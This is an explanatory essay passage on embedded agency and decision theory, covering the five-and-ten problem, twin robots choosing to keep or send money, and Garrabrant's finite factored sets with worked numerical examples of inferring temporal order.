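MIRI's theorists are especially interested in embedded agents, which are part of the world they reason about. A doctor can treat her choice of operation as an intervention because her model includes the patients but not her. Pearl conceded that if a model includes the whole universe, nobody is outside it to intervene. An embedded agent has a similar problem whenever its model includes its own reasoning.

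Suppose a robot can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and decides by working out what follows logically from each choice. Now suppose it has proved that it will take the $5. The statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is then also true, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So the robot compares $5 with nothing and takes the $5, which makes its proof correct. (A theorem by the logician Martin Löb can be used to show that some robots of this kind really would find such a proof.)

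A causal model avoids this mistake. The intervention do(take $10) removes the equation for the robot's choice, so the model no longer implies that the robot takes the $5, and the answer is $10.

It is harder to know which equation to remove if the same program runs in two places. Put two identical robots in separate rooms with identical instructions. Each can keep $1 for itself or have $3 sent to the other. The first robot then receives:

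| | Second robot sends | Second robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| First robot sends | $3 | $0 |
| First robot keeps | $4 | $1 |

If each robot considers an intervention on its own arm alone, keeping earns it $1 more whatever the other does, so both keep and each gets $1. If each considers an intervention on the result of the program they share, both arms change together. Sending then earns each robot $3 and keeping earns each $1, so both send.

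A graph with arrows from the program's result to each arm can represent an intervention on an arm or on the result, but an engineer can carry out only the first. She can jam an arm, but she can't make the same program give a different result from the same input, any more than she can make 7 + 5 equal 13. If she rewrites the program, she is studying a different one. So no trial can measure what would have happened if the original program had given another result. Rice and Manheim report that MIRI's work on decisions is almost entirely about functional decision theory, which, roughly speaking, tells an agent to choose the program's result. Researchers can run robots of both designs to see which earn more, but this doesn't test the claims about what would have happened if a program had given another result.

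AXRP's episode *9* (2021), a podcast interview with Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who worked at MIRI, has a similar example from chess. My guess about your next move influences my move, which influences your next move. We can avoid a loop by treating the guess and the move as separate variables:

my guess → my move → your move

But this graph leaves out the fact that the guess is about your move.

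### Finite factored sets

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) replaces causal graphs with a structure that doesn't need a fixed list of variables. It starts with a finite set of possible worlds. Any way of sorting the worlds into groups counts as a variable. A factorization is a set of variables, called factors, such that choosing one value for each factor always leaves exactly one world. The number of worlds is therefore the product of the number of values each factor can take (MIRI, *Finite Factored Sets*, 2021).

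The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common. Orthogonality also has a conditional version, and the main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Conditional orthogonality therefore plays the same role for factored sets as d-separation does for graphs.

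In slides for a talk, Garrabrant applies these definitions to a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and its neighbours'. The factors are the cells' starting states. After one step, a cell's history is a block of 9 starting cells, and after three steps it is a block of 49. A cell at step 1 comes before a cell at step 3 if the block of 9 lies inside the block of 49, which happens when the two cells are at most two rows and two columns apart. That is also as far as influence can travel in two steps, so the definition of "before" gives the right answer here.

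The definitions can also reveal an order that a graph of the given variables would miss. Suppose a log has two columns, X and Y. One records the signals sent down a noisy line and the other records the signals received, but nobody remembers which is which. The proportions are:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| X = 0 | 0.02 | 0.18 |

These figures fit an arrow in either direction. Let Z be whether X and Y differ. They differ 10% of the time whether X is 1 or 0, but 3% of the time when Y is 1 and 31% when Y is 0. So Z is independent of X but not of Y. If this independence is not a coincidence, the histories of X and Z share no factors.

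Any two of the three variables determine the third. Since Y and Z determine X, every factor in X's history must be in the history of Y or Z. None of these factors is in Z's history, so they are all in Y's. By the same argument, Y's history contains all of Z's. Y's history therefore contains every factor in X's history and also those in Z's, so X comes before Y and must be the column of signals sent.

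A researcher using graphs could reach the same conclusion if she thought of adding Z, but nothing in a log with two columns would prompt her to do so. If she added every variable she could define, many would be functions of one another, and the usual methods handle such variables badly. The same reasoning applies to the two particles whose positions somebody redescribed as the mixtures C and D. Because the positions are independent of each other, they come before both mixtures. Causal abstraction gave no reason to prefer either description. ("Before" is a technical term here, since the mixtures describe the particles at the same moment as the positions do.)

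The method needs an assumption like faithfulness, which can fail in simple cases. If half the signals sent were 1s, Z would be independent of both columns, and the argument would place each column before the other. Someone still has to choose the set of possible worlds.

*Factored space models* (2024) develops the idea for variables at different levels of detail. For instance, the data might be the pixels of an image and the causes the positions of objects, which are functions of the pixels. This could help with the chess example, where a guess is a coarse description of a move. But the 2021 theorem is about independence, and the theory's order shows which variables come first. Neither replaces do(x), so the two robots can't use them to decide whether to keep the dollar or send the three.
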